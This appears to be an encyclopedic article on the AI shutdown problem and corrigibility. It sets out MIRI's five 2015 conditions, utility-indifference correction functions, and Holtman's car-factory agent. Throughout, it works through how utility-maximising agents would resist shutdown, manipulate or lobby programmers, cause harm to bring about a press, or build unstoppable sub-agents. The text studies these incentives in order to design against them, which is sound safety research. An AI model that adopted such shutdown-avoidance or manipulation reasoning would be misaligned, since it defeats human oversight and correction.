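# Claims That an Agent Design Meets Every MIRI Shutdown Condition

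## The shutdown problem and the five conditions set in 2015

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when people press its shutdown button, does not interfere with the button, and otherwise does its work competently. It is part of the study of corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers step in to correct it. Later authors mostly start from the version in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. MIRI announced the paper on 18 October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and Soares presented it at a conference in Austin the following January.

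The four authors listed five conditions for a solution and said they knew of no design that met them all. Others have since claimed to have one. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) described agents that he said satisfy all five conditions and a sixth of his own. More than four years later, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still classed corrigibility as an open problem, to its authors' knowledge.

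### Why an agent would resist shutdown

The agents in this literature are expected utility maximisers. Each has a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible history of the world, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. A chess robot can't play chess without power, so a plan that ends with the robot switched off scores worse than one that keeps it running. Omohundro (2008) used this example to argue that goal-driven systems will resist being turned off and will try to copy themselves to other machines, even though nobody programmed them to do either. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to one if-then statement about chess and off switches, and recalled listeners who had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

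The same reasoning applies to changes to the agent's goal. If programmers replace its utility function, the agent will pursue something else, and its current function gives that future a low score. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep its current function, which the literature calls utility preservation. Soares and colleagues point out that this incentive remains even if the agent can work out that the programmers meant to install another goal. Their intentions only matter to the agent if its utility function gives them weight.

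*Utility indifference*, a page on the reference site Arbital, explains why an agent might delete a shutdown routine written into its code. Suppose an agent searches for ways to make more paperclips, can edit its own code, and correctly predicts that the routine would reduce paperclip production. Its search will then identify deleting the routine as a good way to make paperclips. The programmers have changed the agent's behaviour without changing its goal, so the agent still has a reason to change the behaviour back. A stable off switch therefore has to be part of what the agent maximises.

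Shutdown is not a problem for weaker systems. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that has no knowledge that people could shut it down and no means of stopping them. The problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other machines without a button.

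Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that the general argument needs more premises than its users supply. An agent may have many goals, which may include respect for human wishes. Such an agent would treat an emphatic request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would end badly, and so as a reason to stop. Soares and colleagues had looked at a related idea, an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function, and were not reassured. They imagine an agent built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect that they can voice dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

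Thorstad's agent defers because its makers built respect for human wishes into its goals in roughly the right form, while the 2015 paper is about agents whose makers got the goals wrong. His objection therefore bears on how common shutdown resistance will be. It leaves open what to do about an agent whose goal favours resistance, which is the question the five conditions address.

### The five conditions

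The authors did not expect anyone to bolt a literal shutdown button onto a machine and call it safe. They chose the button because shutting down is the crudest form of correction, and therefore a small case in which to study the rest. Their programmers have two utility functions to hand. The normal goal, U_N, is a first attempt at what the agent should do while nobody has pressed the button, and it may contain errors. The shutdown goal, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one utility function U that meets these conditions:

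1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must give the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U must give the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in any other way.
4. U must give the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successor agents only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

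A sub-agent is a separate system that the agent builds, such as a crane controller. A successor agent is the modified version of the agent or the system that replaces it. Without condition 4, an agent could switch itself off on command and leave running a hundred machines that don't respond to the button.

"Corrigibility" says that a solution must meet "at least" these conditions, and admits that it was not yet clear what corrigible behaviour involves.

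A few pages earlier, the same paper describes a corrigible agent more loosely, in four parts, and readers sometimes confuse this description with the five conditions. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

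The four-part description is broader than the five conditions. It covers alteration as well as shutdown, and it rules out deception in general, whereas conditions 2 and 3 concern only the button press. None of the five conditions mentions repairing a broken button. An agent could therefore satisfy all five and still fall well short of the four-part description. Thorstad presents the four-part list as the original statement of the shutdown problem, but in the 2015 paper that list defines corrigibility, and the five conditions are the ones given for the shutdown problem. Thornley's version of the problem has three parts: the agent should shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause the button press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. This version leaves out condition 4. Thornley also distinguishes the shutdown problem from corrigibility, which he says in a footnote requires the agent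 to repair the button, be open to modification, and pass both on to new agents. A claim to have solved "the shutdown problem" can therefore mean different things depending on which list was used.

### A model in three steps

Soares and colleagues test candidates for U in a very small model. The agent takes one action, a1, from a finite set. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent makes one observation, o, which reveals whether they pressed it and may contain other information. The agent then takes a second action, a2, and the episode ends. The utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores the whole sequence.

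The agent reasons backwards, predicting that after each possible observation it will take whichever a2 gives the highest U. For each first action a1, it averages the resulting scores over the possible observations, then picks the a1 with the best average. The probability of each observation depends on a1, and this is how the model represents manipulation. For example, lying to the programmers and locking the door to the room with the button are both first actions that change the chance of a press.

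### Why a fixed reward fails

The simplest way to combine the goals is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and, if somebody does, to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down and a smaller one for anything else. Any such pair of rewards meets condition 1. Whether conditions 2 and 3 hold depends on how the shutdown reward compares with what the agent can get by working normally.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can leave the button alone. It can also spend effort worth 1 unit of normal work to push the chance of a press down to 0.1, or spend the same effort to push it up to 0.9. If the agent leaves the button alone and shutdown pays nothing, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it pays to prevent the press, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1. The same sum for other rewards gives:

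| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent the press | Pay to cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

With a reward of 0, the agent works to prevent the press, which breaks condition 2, and with a reward of 20, it works to cause the press, which breaks condition 3. In this example, it does not try to influence the press only when the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. The range narrows as the utility lost to manipulation falls, so if manipulation reduces utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025. Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper generalize this result. The agent will take any manipulative action that reduces utility under U_N if the action makes a press less likely and the reward is low enough, or if it makes a press more likely and the reward is high enough.

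Giving the button press too much value is more alarming than giving it too little. An agent that strongly wants the button pressed but cannot reach it has to get the programmers to press it, and deliberately causing harm is an effective way to do that.

Holtman found the same pattern in a simulated car factory. His agent can build ten cars per time step, or build nine and use the spare capacity to make the button press come earlier or later. Petrol cars earn the most before the press but earn a negative reward afterwards, so the agent switches to electric cars. Holtman varied the reward for each electric car built after the press from 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. The agent worked to delay the press when the reward was 1.5 or below, worked to bring it forward at 2.5 or above, and only built cars at 2.0.

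In the three-step model, programmers can build in the balance point by setting the shutdown reward equal to the most the agent can earn without a press, here 10. But they would have to know that figure before starting the agent, and it can change afterwards. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. If a windfall raises the value of normal work from 10 to 50 while the shutdown reward stays at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 30, and preventing the press is worth 45.1 after subtracting what the agent gives up to do so. An agent that loses money has the opposite incentive. People can't simply choose the right reward when they press the button either, since, as Holtman notes, the agent could then try to influence their choice.

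### The correction function

In 2015, Soares and colleagues examined a remedy that lets the agent do the balancing itself. The idea came from Armstrong (2010), who in *Utility indifference* imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would try to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considered making the AI indifferent to the detonation. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) developed an indifferent agent for the related problem of agents that learn their values and have a motive to tamper with the learning process. Soares and colleagues adapted the technique to the shutdown button.

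Their utility function is:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2), if o shows no press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1), if o shows a press

The added term f is the correction function:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

Here E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes a1 and no press follows. The first half of f compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses through the press, and the second half subtracts what it expects to gain from the shutdown goal. Because f depends only on a1, which is already fixed when the press occurs, it adds the same amount to every possible second action and cannot change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises U_S, so it shuts down and condition 1 is met.

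The agent's expectations before the press take two lines. If no press comes, U is just U_N:

E[U | not pressed; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]

If a press does come, the two U_S terms cancel:

E[U | pressed; a1] = E[U_S | pressed; a1] + E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]

The two results are equal, so the probability of a press drops out of the average, and E[U; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]. In the table's example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not it is pressed, and either kind of manipulation is worth 9. The agent will not give up any utility to shift the odds of a press. If it wins the lottery, the values of both branches rise together.

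But under what is left of the formula, the agent ranks its first actions purely by how well they turn out if nobody presses the button. In the words of Theorem 5, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes "the button will not be pressed". The agent doesn't actually hold this belief, since it assigns the press an accurate probability and shuts down when the press comes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call such behaviour effective disbelief. Their theorem about it covers only events whose probability the agent cannot influence, and an agent can usually influence whether a shutdown button is pressed. Both of the failures that Soares and colleagues found follow from this disbelief.

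### Machinery that nobody can stop

Suppose the agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software for the heavy machinery. With a little extra work, it can make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button. Say the project is worth 100 under U_N with this feature and 100.01 without it. A press is worth 0 under U_S if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it keeps going.

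With the feature, f is 100 − 0 = 100, and the agent's total after a press is 0 + 100 = 100. Without the feature, f is 100.01 − (−1,000) = 1,100.01, and the total after a press is −1,000 + 1,100.01 = 100.01. Because f exactly offsets the penalty for runaway machinery, the agent gets a higher total without the feature and leaves it out.

Theorem 6 states this for every pair of actions. The agent takes the one that is better under U_N, however small the gain and however large the loss under U_S. Because it thinks nobody will ever press the button, it sees no value in mechanisms that only matter if someone does. It therefore won't accept any loss under U_N to keep its sub-agents stoppable, or to keep its own shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code, so condition 4 fails completely.

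Arbital finds the same flaw in the formula from Armstrong's 2010 report and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. It attributes the flaw to the minus sign before the shutdown goal, since a disaster under U_S makes the subtracted term smaller and the compensation larger. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's newer version, then forthcoming, avoids this failure, but that its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and can take bad gambles as a result.

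Armstrong and O'Rourke found a milder form of the problem in 2017. They generalised the correction function to any planned switch from one reward function to another, and saw that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal. In the construction site example, subtracting 99% of U_S leaves the agent 10 units worse off after a press if the machinery keeps running, so the agent would write the halting feature as long as it put the chance of a press above about one in a thousand. But the two branches would no longer balance exactly, and an agent that had already built the runaway machinery would have 10 units' worth of reason to prevent the press.

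### The coin and the arm

The correction function was supposed to secure conditions 2 and 3, and it does so against the manipulative actions in the table. The 2015 paper then describes another kind of manipulation. In its example, the agent observes a coin toss as well as the state of the button, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever else happens. The agent can either watch the coin or build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

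If the agent watches, a missing press gives it no information about the coin, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. Its expected utility given no press is then 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, so it builds the arm.

The arm doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. When it lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the correction function credits the agent with the utility it would expect given that the button is not pressed. Because the arm presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the credit is 10. The agent therefore receives the same credit for tails as for heads, but it does so by causing its own shutdown, which condition 3 forbids.

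Suppose instead that somebody else has built an arm that presses the button on heads. Now no press means tails, the agent's expected utility is 0, and removing the arm raises it to 5. Removing the arm prevents a press, which breaks condition 2.

The coin and the arm are harmless, but "Corrigibility" warns about larger versions of the same behaviour. The agent could take a gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of winning and arrange to be shut down whenever it loses. If it cannot reach the button, it could commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointment so that the programmers press it. And if the programmers would tend to press the button after very good news, as judged by the agent's flawed U_N, the agent has an incentive to alter the programmers.

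Other formulas have this problem too. Arbital describes an agent that gives its normal goal 75% of the weight and its shutdown goal 25%, whatever the actual chance that the button is pressed. If an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, this agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, because its calculation then gives a strike only the 25% weight assigned to a press.

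Soares and colleagues thought that this failure might be fixable. They compared it to a problem with evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised the theory as a policy of managing the news. An agent that considered what its action would cause, instead of what the absence of a press would reveal, might see no point in the arm. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a rule along these lines, which treats the state of the button as if it had been set from outside and so cuts its connection to the coin. Arbital records a suspicion that such an agent would misbehave differently, since it cannot account for real correlations between the button and the rest of the world.

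Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 formula also changes the sum, because it sets the bonus at what the agent could still earn under its old goal given what has actually happened, including the coin toss. After tails, that amount is 0, so the arm would add nothing to the 5. However, the formula assumes that the switch happens at a set time, and a button press that depends on the agent's conduct is a harder case.

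### The verdict of 2015

The correction function meets condition 1. It also meets condition 5 on what the authors call "an appropriate interpretation", though the coin example made them uneasy about how it does so. It fails conditions 2 and 3 whenever the agent can link the button press to good or bad news, and it fails condition 4 outright. The authors thought the condition 4 failure was harder to repair because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also saw a tension between conditions 4 and 5.

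"Corrigibility" (2015) sets aside the difficulty of defining a good shutdown goal by assuming that the programmers already have one. It is unclear, for example, what an agent should do if the command comes while it is halfway through putting up a building. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the work first would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

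*Corrigibility* does not prove that the five conditions are impossible to meet together. Its theorems concern only the fixed reward and one correction function. Beyond those, it suggests only that perhaps no simple combination of that form would work, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation for a framework nobody had yet described. In 2015, the researchers knew of no solution that met all five conditions.

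## The designs and what their authors claimed

Readers posted the first fixes in the comments under the announcement of the 2015 paper. MIRI replied cautiously that one of them seemed to meet all five conditions. Holtman made a firmer claim for his 2019 agent, supported by proofs and simulations. These designs keep the 2015 paper's single combined score but change how the agent calculates its compensation for a press of the shutdown button. In 2025, Aran Nayebi claimed that his own design met all five conditions. It ranks several separate objectives instead of combining them into one score.

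### The readers' proposals

A reader called Karl started from the example of the coin and the arm, in which the agent inflates its credit by arranging a press whenever the news is bad. Karl's version credits the agent with the most it could still have earned from the observation it actually made:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2), if o shows no press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + max_b U_N(a1, o, b) − max_b U_S(a1, o, b), if o shows a press

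Here max_b means the highest score that any second action b would bring. The observation includes the coin. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the best available U_N is 0, so the agent gets no credit. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the coin, and if building it lowers the expected score by any amount, the agent won't build it. Karl's agent picks its first action as a U_N-maximiser would if it expected to go on maximising U_N even after a press.

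Karl's change does not help the design meet condition 4, because the shutdown goal still cancels out. The agent at the construction site would still leave out the halting feature.

A second reader, who had no connection with MIRI, wanted the shutdown goal to count when the agent chooses its first action. The reader's early attempt had the agent maximise the sum of two expectations, U_N given no press and U_S given a press. Karl pointed out that this agent would have news to manage on both sides. It would want a press after bad news for U_N and would want to avoid one after bad news for U_S. The second reader then combined the two ideas:

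U(a1, o, a2) = (1 − p) U_N(a1, o, a2) + p max_b U_S(a1, o, b), if o shows no press

U(a1, o, a2) = p U_S(a1, o, a2) + (1 − p) max_b U_N(a1, o, b), if o shows a press

The designers choose p, a number between 0 and 1, and it never changes. In each line only one term depends on the second action, so the agent maximises U_N if nobody presses and U_S if somebody does. Once it has done that, both lines come to the same total:

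(1 − p) max_b U_N(a1, o, b) + p max_b U_S(a1, o, b)

The agent therefore neither gains nor loses if a given observation counts as a press, and it has no reason to interfere with the button for the sake of the goal it will end up with. It chooses its first action as if shutdown had a fixed probability p. Karl's agent is the limiting case as p shrinks towards 0. (In this formula p can't be exactly 0, because U_S would then drop out of the second line and the agent would have no reason to shut down.)

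Suppose a first action gains 1 unit under U_N and loses 100 under U_S, as leaving out a stop mechanism might. With p = 0.05, the agent scores the action at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 and rejects it. With p = 0.001, the score is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899, and the agent takes it. In general, the agent takes the action only if p is below 1/101, just under 1%. So a design with p near 0 has the same problem with condition 4 as the 2015 correction function, while a larger p gives the agent some reason to keep its machinery stoppable.

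The strength of that reason depends on the stakes. With p = 0.05, a loss of 100 under U_S outweighs a gain of 1 under U_N but not a gain of 6, which would bring the total to 0.7. The second reader noticed this weakness and gave the example of an AI that decides it must take over the world in order to save it, builds an army of sub-agents to do so, and judges that making them stoppable isn't worth the added risk of failure. Decisions with high stakes under U_N are also the dangerous ones. Raising the weight on U_S for every decision would let it dominate the small ones, so the reader suggested that U_S itself should penalise large failures more heavily than small ones. Whoever writes U_S would then have to solve the problem.

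A MIRI researcher replied that the method seemed to meet every condition in the paper and that MIRI had found something similar but had not yet written it up. The researcher was not very confident in it and expected further undesirable properties to turn up.

An objection came up in the same discussion. The researcher had restated the formula in causal terms, so that the agent calculates what it would expect if something outside the world had set the state of the button. Another reader imagined an agent whose button is certain to be pressed, and a stranger who offers it 2 units of U_N if there is no press, in exchange for 1 unit now. The agent should refuse, and it does if the payout depends on what people physically do to the button. But the stranger can make the payout depend on the internal variable in which the agent records a press. The formula evaluates U_N in an imagined case where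 that variable reads "not pressed", so the deal looks worth −1 + 2 = 1. The agent takes the deal and loses 1 unit, because the button is pressed and it gets nothing back. The researcher accepted the objection and could suggest only a patch that looked inelegant and hard to build.

### The cost of a fixed probability

The number p stays the same whatever the real chance of a press, so the agent acts on a false belief. If p is 0.05 and the real chance is 50%, the agent takes an action that gains 1 under U_N and loses 10 under U_S, because it scores the action at 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. At the real odds, the action is worth 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The agent can also be too cautious. If the real chance is one in 10,000, it still turns down an action that gains 1 under U_N and loses 100 under U_S, although that action is worth about 0.99. Whether an agent that gives up this much normal performance still meets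 condition 5 depends on how strictly one reads the word "otherwise" in that condition.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines a close relative of this design. It adds a hidden three-sided die. With a tiny probability, an invisible mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does, and with the same probability, a mechanism forces it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent cares about U_N only in the worlds where the button is held up and about U_S only in the worlds where it is forced down, in fixed proportions. Pushing the button changes nothing in either kind of world, so the agent has no reason to push it or guard it. Until it sees the state of the button, it pursues a weighted average of the two goals, so it gathers resources and puts off important decisions.

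This agent makes bad bets. Suppose people have announced that they will press the button, and someone offers the agent a bet in which it gains 3 units of a resource if the button stays up and loses 1 unit if the button is pressed. If both goals value the resource equally and have equal weight, the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. It accepts and almost certainly loses, because it treats the button's position as independent of people's intentions.

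The other problem, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is more worrying. If people press the button and it fails, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent cares about U_N in exactly the worlds where the button fails, so it has a reason to make sure beforehand that people won't resist, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. People could promise not to use bombs if the button fails, but *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* calls this remedy brittle and unrealistic. The paper leaves open whether any form of utility indifference avoids the problem.

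The second reader's agent would refuse the bet on the button, because it scores each observation as it actually occurs and the observation shows who won. Its only false belief is about which goal it will pursue afterwards. Resistance is a harder problem, because the term max_b U_N after a press measures how well the agent would do if it ignored the press and carried on. In a model with more than three steps, people would fight an agent that did this, so it would have a reason to weaken them in advance.

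### Holtman's agent and its car factory

Koen Holtman came to the problem from outside the field. He has a doctorate in software design, had worked as an experimental physicist and a standards developer, and wrote the paper while living on his savings, as he explained when announcing it on the forum LessWrong. He wanted a safety layer that designers could add to any utility-maximising agent, however capable, by transforming its original reward function. The second version of the paper, from April 2020, changes the notation but not the substance of the proofs.

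Holtman's running example is a car factory run by an agent. At each step, the agent builds ten cars, petrol or electric, or gives up one petrol car to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 before the button press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people finish deliberating and press the button at the end of step 6. Holtman suggests reading the press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and the rewards as profit margins. A parameter sets how many steps one act of lobbying moves the press. It represents everything that makes lobbying effective, including the agent's intelligence and the weakness of the institutions it lobbies. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward of 10 in the next step is worth 9 now.

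The agent knows the physics of its world perfectly and searches through every possible course of action. That physics includes people, their institutions, the weather and any machines the agent builds. An action is a set of commands to any device or sub-agent that might exist, and commands to things that don't exist have no effect. Holtman assumes that the sensors that count cars work correctly, so the agent cannot raise its score by building something that only looks like a car.

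Holtman's main change to the 2015 model is to make the reward function part of the world. In the three-step model, the reward function U sits outside the world and nothing can alter it. Holtman calls such functions Platonic. An agent has no reason to protect a Platonic reward function, and he thinks this partly explains why the 2015 paper found no incentive to preserve shutdown behaviour. He therefore splits the state of the world into two parts, written rx, where r is the reward function in the agent's core and x is everything else. Accidents, attackers or the agent itself can change r.

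At each step the agent reads the r that it finds in its core and picks the action a that maximises

Σ p(rx, a, sy) × [ r(rx, sy) + γ V(r, sy) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state sy, in which s is the reward function at that point and y is the rest of the world. The probability of reaching that state is p(rx, a, sy), and γ is the discount factor. V(r, sy) is the value of the future from sy onwards. The agent's present function r does the scoring, but s determines how the successor will behave:

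V(r, sy) = Σ p(sy, a*, tz) × [ r(sy, tz) + γ V(r, tz) ]

Here a* is the action that an agent with reward function s would choose, and tz is the state after that.

If the factory agent rewrote its reward function so that an electric car counted for 3 before the button is pressed, its successor would switch to electric cars and score 30 per step. But the present agent evaluates that future with its current reward function, which gives 10 for ten electric cars and 20 for ten petrol cars, so it leaves the function alone. Holtman cites a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2016) that agents of this type have an incentive to keep their successors' reward functions equivalent to their own.

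Holtman's design uses utility preservation, an agent's tendency to protect its reward function, which the 2015 paper treated as the source of the problem. If the reward function contains the shutdown goal and the compensation for a press of the shutdown button, an agent that protects its reward function also protects its shutdown behaviour. In the discussion under his announcement, Holtman said that the agent might know how to disable the safety layer and still not do it, because the layer gives the agent an incentive to preserve it.

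This part of the design has two refinements. An agent might swap its reward function for an equivalent one, which is harmless but complicates the proofs, so the final version breaks ties in favour of actions that leave the function unchanged. Holtman also describes an optional penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, which makes the agent much harder to bribe. If the penalty is too high, the agent devotes a lot of resources to protecting its core from giant meteorites, and an extortionist can get two cars from it with a barely credible threat.

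### The correction function f_c

The full reward function has three cases, with R_N as the normal goal and R_S as the goal after the press:

R = R_N + g, while nobody has pressed the button

R = R_S + f, in the step just after the press

R = R_S, in every later step

The slots f and g are places for functions that improve corrigibility. With both set to zero, the result is an ordinary agent that obeys the button but lobbies against it. Writing R'_N for R_N + g, Holtman fills the first slot with

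f_c = V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

The first term is the value, measured by the normal goal, of the future in which an agent with that goal acts from the exact state of the world when the button is pressed. The second is the value, measured by the shutdown goal, of the future in which an agent with the shutdown goal acts instead. The agent receives the difference once, when the button is pressed.

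The arithmetic is easiest if the factory runs forever (g = 0). Ten petrol cars a step earn 20, and the discounted sum 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … is 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200. After a press, the agent's best option is to build electric cars, which earn 10 a step, or 100 in total after discounting. The correction f_c is therefore 200 − 100 = 100. An agent that has just seen the press expects 100 from electric cars plus the correction of 100, which equals the 200 that an agent without a press expects from petrol cars.

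An agent with no correction function expects 200 − 100 × 0.9⁶ = 146.9 if the press comes after six steps of petrol production, and 152.2 if it comes after seven. When one act of lobbying delays the press by a full step, this agent gains 5.3 and loses at most 2, the reward for one petrol car, so it does better by lobbying. The corrected agent expects 200 on either date. If it lobbies in the first step, it gets 18 instead of 20 and then a future worth 0.9 × 200 = 180, for a total of 198, which is 2 less than it would get without lobbying.

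Holtman's simulated factories have finite lifetimes, so the sums are smaller. If a run lasts 25 steps and the button is pressed after step 6, 19 steps remain. Petrol cars would then be worth about 173 and electric cars 86.5, and f_c would also be 86.5.

Like the 2015 correction function, f_c is already fixed when the button is pressed, so the agent meets condition 1. Unlike the 2015 agent, it can't use a press to avoid the loss from bad news. Suppose a fire permanently halves the factory's output, and the agent has arranged for the fire to set off the button. Petrol production would now be worth 100 and electric production 50, so f_c is 50 and the total is 100, the same as the damaged factory would have earned without a press. Under the 2015 formula, the agent could have collected the value of an undamaged factory. Karl's formula gives the same result in the three-step model, because f_c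 is again the value of carrying on from the actual situation minus the value of the shutdown goal in that situation.

This design has the same drawback. Before the press, the agent plans as if it will keep its normal goal forever. Suppose it can give up one step's production, worth 20, for a new line that doubles petrol-car output from the next step on. It values the new line at 0.9 × 200 = 180, even if people press the button in the next step and the line never builds a car. Holtman warns against explaining this as a belief that nobody will press the button, because the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will come, and in some unusual cases that prediction affects what it does. Holtman later described the same agents as utility maximisers that plan in a counterfactual world. That plan includes the future in which people press the button and the agent carries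 on regardless, so Yudkowsky's worry about people who resist applies here too, although in the car factory people do nothing more after the press.

### The penalty g_c and condition 6

With f_c alone, the agent has no reason to preserve anything that only the shutdown goal needs. Suppose a fault will soon destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars, and the agent can prevent it by building one fewer petrol car, which would lose it 2 units. If the fault happens, the best an agent with the shutdown goal can do is build nothing, so V(R_S, R_S x) falls from 100 to 0. But f_c rises from 100 to 200 in response, so the total after a press is still 200. The agent therefore keeps the 2 units and lets the fault happen. After the press, it stops building petrol cars, as it should, but it can no longer build electric ones, so the factory stands idle.

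This is the construction site problem in another form. Holtman deals with it in the second slot:

g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < 5, and 0 otherwise

At every step before the press, the agent evaluates how well an agent with the shutdown goal would do if it took over at that moment. If the result is less than 5, the agent loses 10,000. The penalty term g_c is part of R'_N, which appears in f_c, so the penalty also enters the compensation the agent receives at the press. In the endless factory, losing the electric line now incurs a penalty of 10,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,000 whether people press or not. The agent gives up one petrol car to save the line, and it still has nothing to gain by influencing the press.

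The same term covers some sub-agents. The agent can build a second assembly line, controlled by a sub-agent, that makes ten petrol cars a step. If nobody can stop that sub-agent, each step after the button press brings 10 for electric cars and −20 for petrol cars, and the shutdown value is −10 / (1 − 0.9) = −100. That is below 5, so the penalty applies and the agent doesn't build the line. If the sub-agent obeys a stop signal that takes one step to arrive, the shutdown value is −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, and the agent can build the line without penalty.

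Holtman added a sixth condition to the list to describe the purpose of g_c. It requires the agent to have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for minimally successful shutdown behaviour. Because the condition requires only minimal success, the agent in the endless factory could let its shutdown value decline from 100 to 5 without any penalty. A value of 5 corresponds to one electric car every two steps. Holtman used this threshold in his simulations, and designers of another agent would have to choose their own. Condition 6 brings the list a little closer to the broader 2015 description of a corrigible agent.

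### The claim and its qualifications

In his review of earlier work, Holtman states without reservation that his agents satisfy all five conditions and the sixth. After the main proof, he concludes more carefully that the agent with f_c and g_c will meet all six if assumptions C1 to C3 hold, the universe is friendly to the agent's efforts to avoid the penalty in g_c, and the agent's builders have taken some physical design measures.

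Assumption C1 is that the agents always keep their reward functions intact, while C2 and C3 are that neither the scores nor the physics of the world depend on which of these functions is in the agent's core. An appendix gives a more complicated correction function that doesn't need C3. Holtman thinks that some version of C1 is unavoidable, and he illustrates why with an Unstoppable Weasel that gets into the agent's core and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. Nothing the agent does can keep the Weasel out, so no agent in that universe can be corrigible. In the abstract, Holtman therefore claims corrigibility only for "a large set of non-hostile universes".

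The friendliness that g_c needs is a separate matter. If the agent cannot keep its shutdown value at 5 or above, it incurs the penalty whatever it does, so the penalty no longer influences its choices.

The physical measures concern conditions 2 and 3. The correction function cancels only the incentive that comes from the change of goal, so the agent may still have other reasons to touch the button. A commenter on the 2015 paper described a case in which the programmers press the button with a remote-controlled arm, and a paperclip-making agent takes the arm apart for its metal. The agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown, but people can no longer press the button. Holtman proposes building the agent and the button so that pressing or disabling the button would take resources that the agent would rather use to make cars. He also assumes that R_N itself contains no incentive to manipulate the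 button. On this basis, he claims that the agent meets conditions 2 and 3 "with a high likelihood", which is a weaker claim than he makes for conditions 1 and 5, where he has proofs.

He reads condition 5 as allowing for g_c. Before the button is pressed, his agent acts exactly like one that maximises R'_N. Its behaviour can differ slightly from that of an agent that maximises R_N, as when it gives up a petrol car to save the electric line. For condition 4, he relies partly on an expectation that advanced agents will prefer sub-agents they can stop, because they may later want to give those sub-agents other work.

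The claim also concerns only button-corrigibility, the kind of corrigibility Holtman's design provides. People change a button-corrigible agent's goal by performing a set ritual, such as pressing a button. If the agent notices people planning a press, it has no motive to find out why, since the knowledge would only be useful for lobbying. In the discussion of his paper, Holtman distinguished this from the corrigibility of an agent that learns what people want and accepts their feedback. He regarded the two as independent layers of safety and wanted agents to have both.

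In the 2020 version, Holtman adds that he has since found a case in which an agent that provably satisfies all six conditions may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". He describes the case in a follow-up paper.

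## What the proofs establish

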